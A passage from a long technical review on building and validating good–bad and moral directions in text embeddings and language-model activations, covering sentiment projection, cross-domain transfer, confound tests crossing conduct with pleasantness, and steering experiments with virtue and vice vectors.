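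Suppose the negative centroid is at (0, 0), the neutral one at (4, 3) and the positive one at (10, 0). The vector from negative to neutral is (4, 3), about 37 degrees from the negative–positive line. The vector from neutral to positive is (6, −3), about 27 degrees from that line on the other side. The path from negative through neutral to positive therefore bends by about 63 degrees, the angle between these two vectors.

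In all three corpora, the vectors pointed in broadly similar directions. The negative–positive vector was the closest to both of the others, but it is their sum, so it must lie between them whatever the data. This weakens Lyngbaek and colleagues' interpretation of that closeness as a sign that the negative–positive line is central. It is more informative that the two shorter vectors were not parallel. When the researchers plotted Fiction4 with the negative–positive direction on one axis and the neutral centroid's displacement from it on the other, the texts formed a curved band, which is the banana in the paper's title.

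They leave open what the sideways displacement represents. It may be emotional intensity, because people rated both very positive and very negative sentences in EmoBank as more intense than neutral ones. A good–bad direction could have the same bend, since heroic and atrocious acts are both more dramatic than ordinary ones.

The projection can still rank texts despite the bend, provided that neutral texts fall between the extremes, but the scale may be uneven. If texts lay along an arc whose ends tilt 45 degrees from the line, a step along the arc at either end would change the score only 71 per cent as much as an equal step in the middle. Differences among very good or very bad texts would then look too small. The geometry cannot show whether equal steps along the arc correspond to equal steps in human judgement.

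### Using a direction in another domain

Lyngbaek and colleagues also built a direction from each corpus and tested it on the others. The third corpus consists of 2,895 Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings.

| Texts scored | Direction from Fiction4 | Direction from EmoBank | Direction from Facebook | XLM-RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
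| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Using a direction from another corpus lowered performance by at most 0.04. The direction from Fiction4, which includes nineteenth-century hymns, ranked Facebook posts almost as well as the direction built from Facebook. The classifier ranked Facebook posts better than either direction, probably because it was trained on Twitter posts. Tests on held-out texts gave results similar to the within-corpus figures, so reusing the anchors as test texts did not inflate those figures much.

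Less prominent concepts gave weaker results. For arousal, or emotional intensity, the held-out correlation was 0.65 on Facebook and 0.36 on EmoBank. For dominance, the sense of being in control, it was 0.35. EmoBank's raters also agreed less about arousal and dominance than about sentiment, so noise in the ratings may explain part of the gap.

These results show that the ranking transfers, but they don't show that a given score means the same thing in every domain. In the first study, projection scores correlated with human ratings at 0.62 for Hemingway's prose and 0.70 for Plath's poetry, but at only 0.60 for the two combined. VADER and the XLM-RoBERTa classifier showed no such drop. The most likely explanation is that genre shifts or stretches the projection scores, so the same score corresponds to different ratings in prose and in verse.

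The evidence for transfer also comes from one encoder and two related languages, so it may not extend to others.

### Short posts on a fitness app

In *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, Deng and Li (2026) applied projection on a much larger scale. They collected posts from 177,829 users of Keep, a Chinese fitness app, and combined each user's posts by week into 2,668,298 weekly texts. They trained 200-dimensional GloVe word vectors on fitness posts and built seven axes from anchor words that experts had checked. The axis for goal commitment, for example, contrasts words such as "persistence" with words such as "hesitation". They represented each weekly text as the average of its word vectors.

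Three experts annotated posts for two of the seven axes. Scores along the embedding directions had rank correlations with the experts' judgements of 0.90 for how specific a goal was and 0.85 for physical and emotional state. Counting the same anchor words gave correlations of 0.73 and 0.16, largely because few posts contained any of them; for physical and emotional state, word counting could score only 9.7 per cent of the posts. But Deng and Li had chosen posts that contained a measurable goal or an identifiable bodily or emotional state, so agreement on ordinary posts may be lower.

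Words without a vector pull a text's score towards zero, because the method treats them as vectors of zeros but still counts them towards the text's length. This is a particular problem for short texts. Zero is far from the average score on some axes, although Deng and Li treat it as neutral. For mastery, which contrasts success with failure, the mean was 1.95 and the standard deviation 0.61. Replacing half the words of an average text with unknown ones would halve its score and put it 1.6 standard deviations below average. For goal difficulty, where the mean was −1.08, the same change would put the text 1.3 standard deviations above average. A user with unusual vocabulary could therefore seem both less successful and more burdened.

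Sentence encoders avoid this problem by splitting unfamiliar words into fragments, but a very short text still contains little evidence. Deng and Li tested the effect of text length by using the scores to predict how long users exercised the following week. The table gives the change in log exercise time associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the score.

| Axis | All texts | At least 5 usable tokens | Under 20 usable tokens | 20 or more usable tokens |
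|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal commitment | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.103 |
| Goal specificity | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Goal difficulty | −0.053 | −0.059 | −0.025 | −0.109 |

The signs of the associations stayed the same, which supports Deng and Li's conclusion that very short texts did not create the pattern. But the associations were two to four times as strong in the longer texts. Noise in short texts would produce this difference, although people who write more may also differ in other ways. Researchers comparing groups should therefore check whether one group writes longer posts.

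Even a reliable association can be of little use for predicting an individual's behaviour. A rise of one standard deviation in goal commitment was associated with about 7 per cent more exercise the next week, or roughly one extra minute. Adding the score to a model that already included age, text length, recent changes in exercise and social activity did not increase the explained variance, which stayed at 33.6 per cent. Deng and Li recommend the method mainly for aggregate analysis and call for further validation before anyone applies it to individuals.

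### What separate axes add

Scoring a text on several axes is useful only if the axes measure different things. Deng and Li used four axes for the sources of self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to succeed. Scores on the four axes correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.96. On its own, the axis for encouragement from others had almost no association with later exercise (0.003). In a model with the other three, its coefficient was −0.231. Deng and Li had predicted a negative sign, reasoning that struggling users ask for encouragement, but coefficients can easily change sign when predictors overlap this much.

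In *From Tone to Trajectory*, Feldkircher, Kardos and Nielbo (2026) scored statements by the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve on three axes, which measured support for higher interest rates, optimism about the economy, and uncertainty. They made the axes more distinct by removing anchor phrases that scored strongly on an axis other than their own. They then used the scores, and how they changed through each statement, to explain the next change in interest rates.

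| Axes included | European Central Bank | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 0.138 | 0.187 |
| Interest rates and economy | 0.204 | 0.372 |
| Interest rates, economy and uncertainty | 0.205 | 0.420 |

The figures are shares of variance explained, adjusted for the number of predictors. The economic axis added information at both banks, but the uncertainty axis helped only at the Federal Reserve. A single axis for overall tone could not have shown this difference. In texts about conduct, separate axes for harm and fairness could likewise show which one distinguishes two groups of texts.

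### Ranking, comparing and measuring amounts

The evidence best supports using the scores to rank texts of a similar kind. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.66 means the method orders about 74 per cent of randomly chosen pairs the same way human raters do. That is good enough to find the hundred most positive sentences in a large corpus for someone to read, but not to decide which of two similar sentences is more positive.

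Comparing groups is also reasonable when both write the same kind of text at similar length and the researcher standardises their scores together. Averaging then removes much of the random error. With a correlation of 0.66, the typical error in predicting a single text's rating would be about 0.74 standard deviations. For the average of 100 texts, it would fall to 0.07 if the errors were independent. Averaging does not remove an error that affects a whole group, such as the apparent shift between prose and poetry.

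The evidence does not support using a single score to measure how positive a text is. The prediction error of 0.74 is only about a quarter smaller than the error from guessing the average rating for every text. The scale may also be uneven, and its zero point depends on the researcher's choices, so a text that scores 2 is not twice as positive as one that scores 1.

People in these studies did not judge conduct, so the results for sentiment and wellbeing do not establish that a good–bad direction ranks actions by how right or wrong they are, or that a moral direction would transfer equally well from fiction to Facebook. The agreement between MoralDirection and human judgements does not establish this either, because it was measured on short questions and statements. Establishing these claims would require human moral ratings of the longer texts that researchers want to score.

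## Testing whether the scores measure the intended concept

A researcher can test an evaluative direction by asking five questions, ordered here from the weakest test to the strongest: whether the direction separates anchors that weren't used to build it, whether it outperforms random directions, whether different anchors produce the same direction, whether its scores agree with human ratings, and whether the scores distinguish moral evaluation from closely related qualities. The fifth test is needed because a direction can pass the first four and still measure pleasantness.

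### Separating held-out anchors

The researcher sets aside some anchors from each pole, builds the direction from the rest, and checks whether the held-out good anchors score above the held-out bad ones. If they do, the direction works on sentences beyond those used to build it. It could still be measuring topic, length or style, though, if the good and bad anchors differ in one of these throughout the set, because the held-out anchors would differ in the same way.

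A poor direction can also sort most new anchors correctly. In the earlier noise calculation (D = 0.3 and s = 0.8), the direction built from one independent anchor per pole had a cosine of only 0.26 with the true direction. If the noise spreads evenly over 1,024 dimensions, its standard deviation along any one direction is 0.8/√1024 = 0.025. The poles lie about 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.08 apart along the poor direction, or about three standard deviations, so a cut halfway between them would sort about 94 per cent of new anchors correctly.

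Said and colleagues found a gap between accuracy and stability in Yoruba, and the same gap appears in English. With mean pooling in AfroLlama, one of their models, a classifier labelled 92 per cent of held-out messages correctly, but directions built from separate halves of the data agreed at only 0.46.

### Comparison with random directions

Any direction separates two sets of sentences to some extent, so accuracy should be compared with a baseline. The typical cosine between the evaluative direction and a random unit vector in d dimensions is 1/√d, which is 0.03 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. If we rotate the space so that the evaluative direction becomes the first axis, this cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d.

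With the same invented values, a typical random direction would sort 57 per cent of anchors correctly after the researcher chose the sign that worked better. The best of 100 random directions would reach about 70 per cent. Anyone who tries many encoders or anchor sets and reports the best result should therefore compare it with the best result from the same number of random directions.

Two differences that consist purely of noise have a typical cosine of 1/√d only if embeddings vary equally in all directions. If perpendicular directions account for shares p₁, p₂, … of the variance, the typical cosine is √(p₁² + p₂² + …). In the GPT-2 embeddings that Parupudi measured, one coordinate accounted for 41 per cent of the variance, so chance cosines would typically be at least 0.41, compared with 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 if the variance were equal in all directions.

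A fairer baseline uses the encoder's own variation. The researcher draws two random sets of ordinary sentences, each as large as an anchor set, subtracts one set's average embedding from the other's, and scores the test texts along the resulting direction. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of random directions that do at least as well as the good–bad direction estimates how easily chance could produce the result. *CG-Probes* uses a variant that shuffles the anchors' labels. Neither baseline can detect topic leakage.

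### Agreement between halves of the anchors

Under idealised assumptions, we can use the cosine between the directions from two halves of the anchors to get an estimate for the full set. Let g be the vector that all the anchor differences share, scaled to length 1. We assume each half gives g plus a noise vector of mean squared length ν, perpendicular to g and to the other half's noise.

1. Each half's difference has squared length 1 + ν, and the dot product of the two is 1. Their cosine is therefore c = 1/(1 + ν), which gives ν = (1 − c)/c.
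2. Combining the halves reduces the squared length of the noise to ν/2.
3. The full direction's cosine with g is 1/√(1 + ν/2), which equals √(2c/(1 + c)).

| Cosine between halves, c | Full direction's cosine with g | Expected cosine with a direction from an equally large new set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

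The last column is 2c/(1 + c), the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate a questionnaire's reliability from the correlation between its halves. We can also use the calculation to estimate how many anchors to add. If the agreement between the halves, c, is 0.3, raising the full direction's cosine with g from 0.68 to 0.95 requires about 11 times as many anchors of the same kind.

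Said and colleagues warn that the formula's assumptions may not hold for activations, and their own data include a clear violation. They compared a direction from native Hausa messages with one from the same messages translated into English and back. If both sets estimated the same direction with independent noise, the formula predicted a cosine of 0.81 for one model, but the observed cosine was 0.89. The observed cosine exceeded the prediction in all 15 such comparisons, presumably because the two sets came from the same sentences and so shared errors.

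Related anchors on both sides of a split have the same effect, so anchors that share a topic, template or author should go in the same half. A single split can also be misleading, so Said and colleagues average the results of 100 splits. When they varied which topics they used for choosing the layer and which for measuring agreement, one model's agreement in Yoruba ranged from −0.12 to 0.28.

Even a perfectly stable direction can give an unreliable score to a short text, such as a five-word message. Luongo and colleagues measured the reliability of scores by splitting each participant's answer into odd- and even-numbered units and scoring both halves along the same axis.

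### A stable direction can be wrong

The vector g contains everything that recurs in the anchor differences, including confounds such as sentence length. In the earlier example, a confound equal in magnitude to the evaluative difference limited g's cosine with the intended concept to 0.71. With such a confound, even if the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.9, the full direction's cosine with the concept would be only 0.97 × 0.71 = 0.69.

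Comparing anchor sets built in different ways is a harder test than splitting one set. In one of Said and colleagues' models, directions built from separate halves of the data agreed at 0.70 for native Hausa messages and 0.57 for machine-translated ones. If both sources measured the same thing, the cosine between their directions should have been about 0.77. It was 0.52, and the confidence interval for the shortfall, 0.04 to 0.45, excluded zero, so each source probably contributed something stable of its own. For good and bad conduct, a researcher could likewise compare a direction built from described acts with one built from endorsed norms, or compare directions built from two writers' sentences.

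### Agreement with human ratings

Agreement with human ratings is stronger evidence because the ratings don't depend on the anchors. Two studies ran the broadest tests. They used ten pairs of antonyms for each scale, such as kind–cruel or soft–hard, and compared words' positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale.

| | Kozlowski and colleagues, August 2025 | Kozlowski and Boutyline, April 2026 |
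|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Fixed token vectors | Activations from a middle layer |
| Main models | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion parameters | Llama 3, 3 and 70 billion parameters |
| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | From just over 0.3 to over 0.8 |
| Variance in the scores held by three components | 40 to 55% | Over 70% |

These correlations show that a direction between antonyms usually captures something people recognise. The weakest scales are a reason not to assume that every pair of opposites will work. Model size did not help, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

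A correlation between a model's scores and human ratings is easier to judge if we know how closely people agree with each other. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) estimated this agreement for data on how people characterise concepts. It repeatedly split about 30 participants per concept in half and applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which gave 0.91 for abstract words and 0.97 for concrete ones. Two panels of that size would thus agree less closely on abstract concepts, and a model's scores can't be expected to match either panel perfectly. Moral ratings need their own estimate, because people may disagree more about whether an act is wrong.

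High agreement does not rule out the rival explanations. In the survey, the strongest component was closest to bad–good and sick–healthy, and its extreme words included "fraud" and "thief" at one end and "graceful" and "peace" at the other. Being sick is bad and being graceful is pleasant, but neither is a moral quality. A direction that agrees with this component may therefore measure only valence.

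### Is overlap between scales an error?

The scales overlap in the models as well as in the survey. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, many pairs of directions had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines of 0.1 to 0.3. Chance overlap in a space of over 1,000 evenly used dimensions would be about 0.03 or less. Across pairs of scales, the cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between people's ratings. In the Llama study, three components accounted for over 45 per cent of the variance among the 32 directions in the small model and over 33 per cent in the large one. They would account for 9.4 per cent if the directions were perpendicular and equal in length.

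Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening lowered agreement with the ratings, and they argue from this that the overlap is meaningful. This is a good argument about associations across a vocabulary, such as the one between softness and kindness. But a correlation between two scales shows only that the two qualities tend to occur together. People who associate kindness with softness can still tell them apart, for example by recognising that an act is kind even though it hurts.

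Test items that break the usual association between two qualities can show whether a score measures the intended one. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated morality and grammaticality almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 across the 68 sentences.

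The researchers then used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large encoder to build a moral direction from contrasting phrases such as "morally upstanding" and "unethical", and a grammatical direction from phrases such as "well written" and "poorly written". The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

| Direction | Human ratings of morality | Human ratings of grammaticality |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.82 | 0.01 |
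| Grammatical | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The score meant to measure grammar mostly measured morality, an error that people rating the same sentences did not make. The moral score did not have the reverse problem. The error may be partly because phrases about good writing resemble praise more than they resemble well-formed sentences. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cho and colleagues used grammatically correct and incorrect sentences as anchors in generative models and still found overlap between grammar and morality. In Qwen2.5 7B, scores along the two directions correlated at 0.75 in the layer where the correlation was highest.

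The directions in the generating models had passed ordinary checks. The moral scores correlated with human ratings of 464 other scenarios, and none of the value directions correlated significantly with animal size, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather. But unrelated attributes like these are an easy control, and a moral direction should be tested against the qualities most likely to be mistaken for morality.

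Overlap between scores is therefore accurate when they are meant to summarize which qualities usually occur together, but it is an error when a score is meant to isolate one quality. In practice, the standard for comparison is people's ratings of the same crossed items, and any overlap in the model's scores beyond the overlap in those ratings is error.

### Crossing conduct with pleasantness

Cho and colleagues did not cross morality with pleasantness, which is the harder comparison for a good–bad direction. Freire and colleagues found that some encoders represent pleasantness prominently. *Value as Semantic Embedding*, a workshop paper on embeddings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, reports the resulting mistakes on its moral scale, which scored "winning the lottery" high and "losing my wallet" low, though neither is a moral act.

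A two-by-two test set can measure this problem, which a correlation with a sentiment tool (such as the fairness vector's 0.66 with VADER) can't measure well. The test set combines good and bad conduct with pleasant and unpleasant outcomes, and the table gives an example and an invented average score for each cell.

| | Pleasant outcome | Unpleasant outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | "The neighbour cooked the widow a birthday dinner." (1.2) | "The surgeon amputated the leg to save her." (−0.6) |
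| Bad conduct | "The conman charmed the widow." (0.5) | "The burglar beat the widow." (−1.1) |

The effect of conduct, M, is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6. The effect of pleasantness, V, is the average of the left column minus the average of the right, or 0.85 − (−0.85) = 1.7. Pleasantness therefore changes the score on this direction almost three times as much as conduct does.

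An ordinary test set contains mostly cases like the birthday dinner, which is both good and pleasant, and the beating, which is both bad and unpleasant. Their scores differ by 1.2 − (−1.1) = 2.3, which is M + V, the sum of the moral and pleasantness effects, so a large gap could come from either one. The surgeon's score minus the conman's is −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1, which is M − V, so the surgeon scores lower whenever pleasantness has the larger effect.

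A simple summary is the percentage of surgeon–conman pairs that the direction orders correctly. A score that measured only morality would approach 100 per cent, and one that measured only pleasantness would approach zero. A result of 50 per cent means that morality and pleasantness influence the score about equally, which is a poor result for a moral direction.

An encoder could sort the example sentences by single words, since "conman" is negative and "save" is positive in most contexts. The set should also include sentences whose evaluation depends on the whole event, such as "He charmed the widow into signing away her house" and "She broke two of his ribs restarting his heart". With n independent items per cell and a within-cell standard deviation of 1, M and V each have a standard error of 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 items.

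People should rate every item for both wrongness and pleasantness. Outcomes can legitimately affect moral judgement, so V does not have to be zero. If people's moral ratings gave M = 1.6 and V = 0.3 on a comparable scale, the direction's V of 1.7 would be mostly error. If people's V were also large, much of the overlap would reflect their judgement.

Language models are poor substitutes for these raters. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added positive or negative emotions to descriptions of situations. Positive emotions raised most models' ratings of moral acceptability and negative ones lowered them, but only one human annotator showed the full pattern on a sample of 100 situations. Using a model's labels could therefore introduce the same confusion between emotion and moral acceptability into the test.

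### When no crossed items exist

A researcher who has only ordinary texts, with ratings of morality m and pleasantness v, can estimate how closely the scores s follow morality at a given level of pleasantness. This is the partial correlation:

r(s, m given v) = [r(s, m) − r(s, v) × r(m, v)] / √[(1 − r(s, v)²)(1 − r(m, v)²)]

Suppose the scores correlate at 0.78 with moral ratings, as MoralDirection's scores did with the students' answers. Suppose also, using invented values, that pleasantness correlates at 0.85 with the scores and at 0.80 with the moral ratings. The scores' partial correlation with morality, holding pleasantness constant, is then only 0.32. Their partial correlation with pleasantness, holding morality constant, is 0.60, so the original 0.78 would reflect pleasantness more than morality.

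The same adjustment can remove the effects of length or word frequency. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, derived word scales from recordings of 12 people's brain activity. After he removed the effects of word frequency, predictability and length, one scale still separated animate from inanimate words, with a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. On a second scale, the difference fell to 0.13, which chance could explain. The second scale also had a statistically significant correlation of 0.11 with valence, but a correlation of 0.51 with word frequency, so Andric treated it as a frequency scale.

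Statistical adjustment is weaker than a crossed test set because it depends on how well people rated the confound. If the pleasantness ratings are noisy, adjustment leaves some pleasantness in the scores, which can be mistaken for morality.

### Negation, reversed roles and quoted speech

A direction's scores may also depend on the words in a sentence but not on who did what. Pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in who did what can reveal this.

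| Change | Should score higher | Should score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Negated bad act | "She did not steal the wallet." | "She stole the wallet." |
| Negated good act | "She returned the wallet." | "She did not return the wallet." |
| Reversed roles | "The son forgave the man who betrayed his father." | "The son betrayed the man who forgave his father." |
| Quoted speech | "'Beat the prisoners,' said the sergeant, and the guard refused." | "'Beat the prisoners,' said the sergeant, and the guard agreed." |

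The test needs to include negations of both good and bad acts. If the word "not" lowers every score, the direction will correctly score "did not return the wallet" below "returned the wallet", but it will also wrongly score "did not steal the wallet" below "stole the wallet". Only the two results together will reveal the problem.

The role-reversed sentences contain the same words, so an average of fixed word vectors gives them the same score. Any difference must come from the encoder's use of word order. In the quoted pair, both sentences contain the same violent command, and whether the response is good or bad depends on the final verb. "Agreed" is the more pleasant word, so scoring by pleasantness would tend to give the worse sentence the higher score.

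Scores in the right order are not enough if the gap between them is tiny. The change in meaning should move the score more than a paraphrase does, as in Řeháček and colleagues' counterfactual test. How much a failure matters depends on the texts. Errors on quotations would ruin scores for court reports but might hardly affect a collection of recipes.

Another possibility is that the scores measure moral salience, which is whether a text concerns morality at all. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the directions for different moral foundations share a salience component, although they also keep distinct structure. A direction built from violations and ordinary acts could easily measure salience. Neutral sentences can test for this, because "She filled in the form" should score between a rescue and a murder if the score measures evaluation, whereas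 the rescue and the murder will both fall on the same side of it if the score measures salience.

### Checklist

Most failures call for new anchors or a narrower claim, and none of them alone proves that the encoder lacks the concept.

| Check | Failure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Score held-out anchors | Good and bad anchors overlap almost completely | The recipe has found no usable contrast. Rewrite the anchors or try another encoder. |
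| Compare with directions from random sets of sentences | Many random directions do as well | The result could be chance or a few dominant coordinates. Do not interpret it. |
| Split the anchors by topic, template and author | The halves have a low cosine | The direction depends on the sample. Add anchors before describing what it represents. |
| Build a second set of anchors in a different way | Each set is stable, but their directions differ by more than noise predicts | At least one direction includes something specific to its anchors. Find the difference before combining them. |
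| Correlate the scores with human ratings of the target texts | Agreement is far below the agreement between people | The scores do not rank these texts as people do. Success on other texts does not justify using them here. |
| Cross conduct with pleasantness | The surgeon scores below the conman | Pleasantness outweighs conduct. Call the scale a valence scale. |
| Score neutral texts | Good and bad texts lie on the same side of neutral ones | The direction measures whether a text concerns morality. Add a proper opposite pole. |
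| Reverse negations, roles and responses to quotations | Scores barely change or move the wrong way | The score follows wording. Do not use it for single texts that contain these constructions. |
| Compare separate moral scales on crossed items | The scores overlap more than people's ratings do | The scales are not separate measures. Do not report differences between, say, harm and fairness. |

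## Testing whether a language model uses the direction

Scores along a direction can agree with human ratings and pass every test for confounds even if the model doesn't use that direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with texts about good conduct at (1, 1) and texts about bad conduct at (−1, −1). If the later layers compute the model's verdict from only the second coordinate, the first still separates the texts perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output. Scores can't show which coordinate the model uses, because the two are equal for every text. A researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed and see whether the output changes.

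Changing an activation inside a generating model can change the text, because later layers process the altered activation before the model outputs the next word. An encoder's final embedding doesn't allow this test, because the encoder does nothing further with it. Adding 0.5 times a unit direction to that embedding raises its projection score by 0.5, but this follows from the definition of the dot product and holds for any unit direction.

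### A direction that reads but does not steer

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction that separated prompts well but had no reliable effect on the model's choices. They studied a pattern from behavioural economics, in which people take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after one they have settled. They computed the direction as a difference of means at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using 756 matched pairs of prompts about open and settled outcomes. The direction separated held-out prompts, including some that another model wrote.

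They then added the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. A push of 50 units towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 francs, and an equal push towards "open" raised it by 12. If the direction controlled risk-taking, the two pushes should have had opposite effects. The median change was zero at every strength. The direction slightly affected how the model labelled the scenarios. Without steering, it labelled 14 per cent as settled, and pushes of 100 units changed this to 20 or 12 per cent, depending on the sign of the push.

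This null result could also mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer, token or steering strength. About a quarter of the prompts also dropped out of each comparison because they lacked a usable answer with or without steering. The experiment shows that a direction that successfully reads information from the model may still fail to steer it, but it does not show that the model never uses that information.

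### Adding and removing a direction

The subtraction is the same for activations as for embeddings, but the researcher must choose which layer and tokens to use. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses the final token of the prompt and about 50 pairs per behaviour. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three directions, using the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the prompt's last token. It steers with the response average. Some researchers choose the layer where a classifier detects the concept best. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) instead tries steering at many layers and keeps the one where steering changes the trait most while the text stays coherent, which is a more direct way to choose a layer for steering.

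With h for the activation, v for the unit direction and α for the strength, the two basic interventions are:

- Adding: h′ = h + αv
- Removing: h′ = h − (h · v)v

For h = (4, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection score is 4.8. Adding 2v to h gives (5.2, 4.6) and raises the score to 6.8. Removing h's component along v gives (1.12, −0.84) and lowers the score to zero.

Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to change the output, and removing it tests whether the model relies on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an earlier removal test by Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's direction with a classifier, removed it, and measured the change in the model's performance. The two tests can give different results if the model stores the same information in two places and can use either, since removing one copy may have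 no effect even though adding to that copy changes the output.

A large enough push in any direction will change the model's output, so the test should compare the good–bad direction with random directions of the same length. It should also account for side effects, because a direction may appear more effective only because it disrupts the model more. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* controls for this by comparing directions at strengths that disturb the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

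That paper tests a whole family of directions, where I is the identity matrix and λ can take any positive value:

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A small λ gives a direction close to the least-squares classifier's, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best reading direction was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. It fits the earlier distinction between filters and patterns, for which the paper cites Haufe and colleagues (2014).

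*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests that ordinary classifiers rely partly on directions that have little effect on the model's output. When its classifiers could use only the directions to which later layers respond strongly, steering improved substantially and detection remained nearly as good. The difference of means is the better starting point for a causal test of a good–bad direction, even where a classifier labels texts more accurately.

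### Virtue and vice vectors

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, applied the difference of means to morality. They used the five-foundation version of moral foundations theory and took their vocabulary from English and Chinese moral dictionaries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then wrote pairs of sentences with the same opening and contrasting endings. After "At the animal shelter", the virtuous ending was "I expressed my compassion by volunteering to help them", and the contrasting ending expressed apathy by ignoring the animals' needs.

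The endings match in length and structure, which limits some confounds. But they name the virtue or vice as well as describing the act, so the vectors may partly measure moral vocabulary. The dataset has 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples, which Hu and colleagues did not have people check on a large scale.

They represented each sentence by its last token's activation in a Llama 3.1 model. A linear classifier with ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation, was most accurate at layer 17, at 65.6 per cent against 10 per cent by chance. At that layer, they subtracted each foundation's vice centroid from its virtue centroid to get one vector per foundation.

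Separate classifiers for each virtue and vice were trained in English and in Chinese, and each was tested on the other language. Some transferred much better one way. For disloyalty, the Chinese classifier's accuracy on English was 29 percentage points higher than the English classifier's accuracy on Chinese. For sanctity, the English classifier's accuracy on Chinese was 30 points higher than the Chinese classifier's accuracy on English. Classifiers for violations of sanctity, such as defilement, transferred well both ways, while those for unfairness transferred poorly both ways.

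Hu and colleagues conclude that the model has a shared but different moral subspace in the two languages, and they attribute the asymmetries to culture. For example, they suggest that the Chinese idea of care is broader because it includes the Confucian concept of *ren*, or benevolence. Differences between the dictionaries could explain at least some of these asymmetries more simply. The Chinese dictionary lists incorruptibility under loyalty, but the English scheme would put it under fairness. A classifier trained on one scheme will make errors on the other even if the model represents incorruptibility identically in both languages. The Chinese classifiers also had more than twice as many samples.

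In the steering experiment, the model continued neutral openings while the researchers added a multiple of the vector from the vice centroid to the virtue centroid. GPT-5 then judged each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral. The table gives the percentage judged virtuous.

| Vector | −2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 88 | 92 |
| Sanctity | 17 | 65 | 81 | 90 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 81 | 87 |
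| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 66 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 69 | 61 |

The vectors clearly influence what the model writes, and reversing them reverses the effect, unlike in Walsh and Barkett's experiment. But the results are weaker than Hu and colleagues claim in their summary, where they put virtuous responses above 85 per cent across the foundations and describe the influence as monotonic. Only 76 per cent of responses were virtuous for fairness. For loyalty, the share fell from 69 to 61 per cent when Hu and colleagues doubled the strength, as more continuations became neutral.

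The effect may also not be specifically moral. When the opening described a visit to a historic temple, the negative sanctity vector made the narrator "disgusted by its stench", while with the positive one the narrator admired its serene atmosphere. One continuation is much more pleasant than the other, but neither describes good or bad conduct, so a sentiment vector might have produced the same two continuations.

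Hu and colleagues added each vector to the activations and then ran the ten-class classifier on them. The care vector raised the classifier's probability for care by 0.113, and the sanctity vector raised the probability for sanctity by 0.313. The vectors also affected other foundations. The fairness and loyalty vectors raised the probability for the virtue of authority, and every vector lowered the probability for the vice of sanctity. These results are weak evidence that the model uses the vectors. The classifier and the vectors came from the same dataset, so adding a vector could change the classifier's output even if the model doesn't use that vector.

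Hu and colleagues also fed the vectors back into the model and prompted it to name the most relevant "moral keyword or ethical principle". The fairness and authority vectors both produced "justice", the care vector produced respect for living beings, the loyalty vector produced respect for autonomy, and the sanctity vector produced the principle of doing good. Hu and colleagues take these answers as confirmation of the vectors' meaning, but only the answers for fairness and care closely match their foundations, and the prompt would encourage a moral answer for any vector.

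### One direction for several kinds of verdict

To find out whether a direction is specifically moral, a researcher needs to test it on non-moral judgements. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this in 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, and kept the 227 pairs on which five annotators largely agreed.

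| Kind of pair | Number | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Normative but not moral | 107 | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
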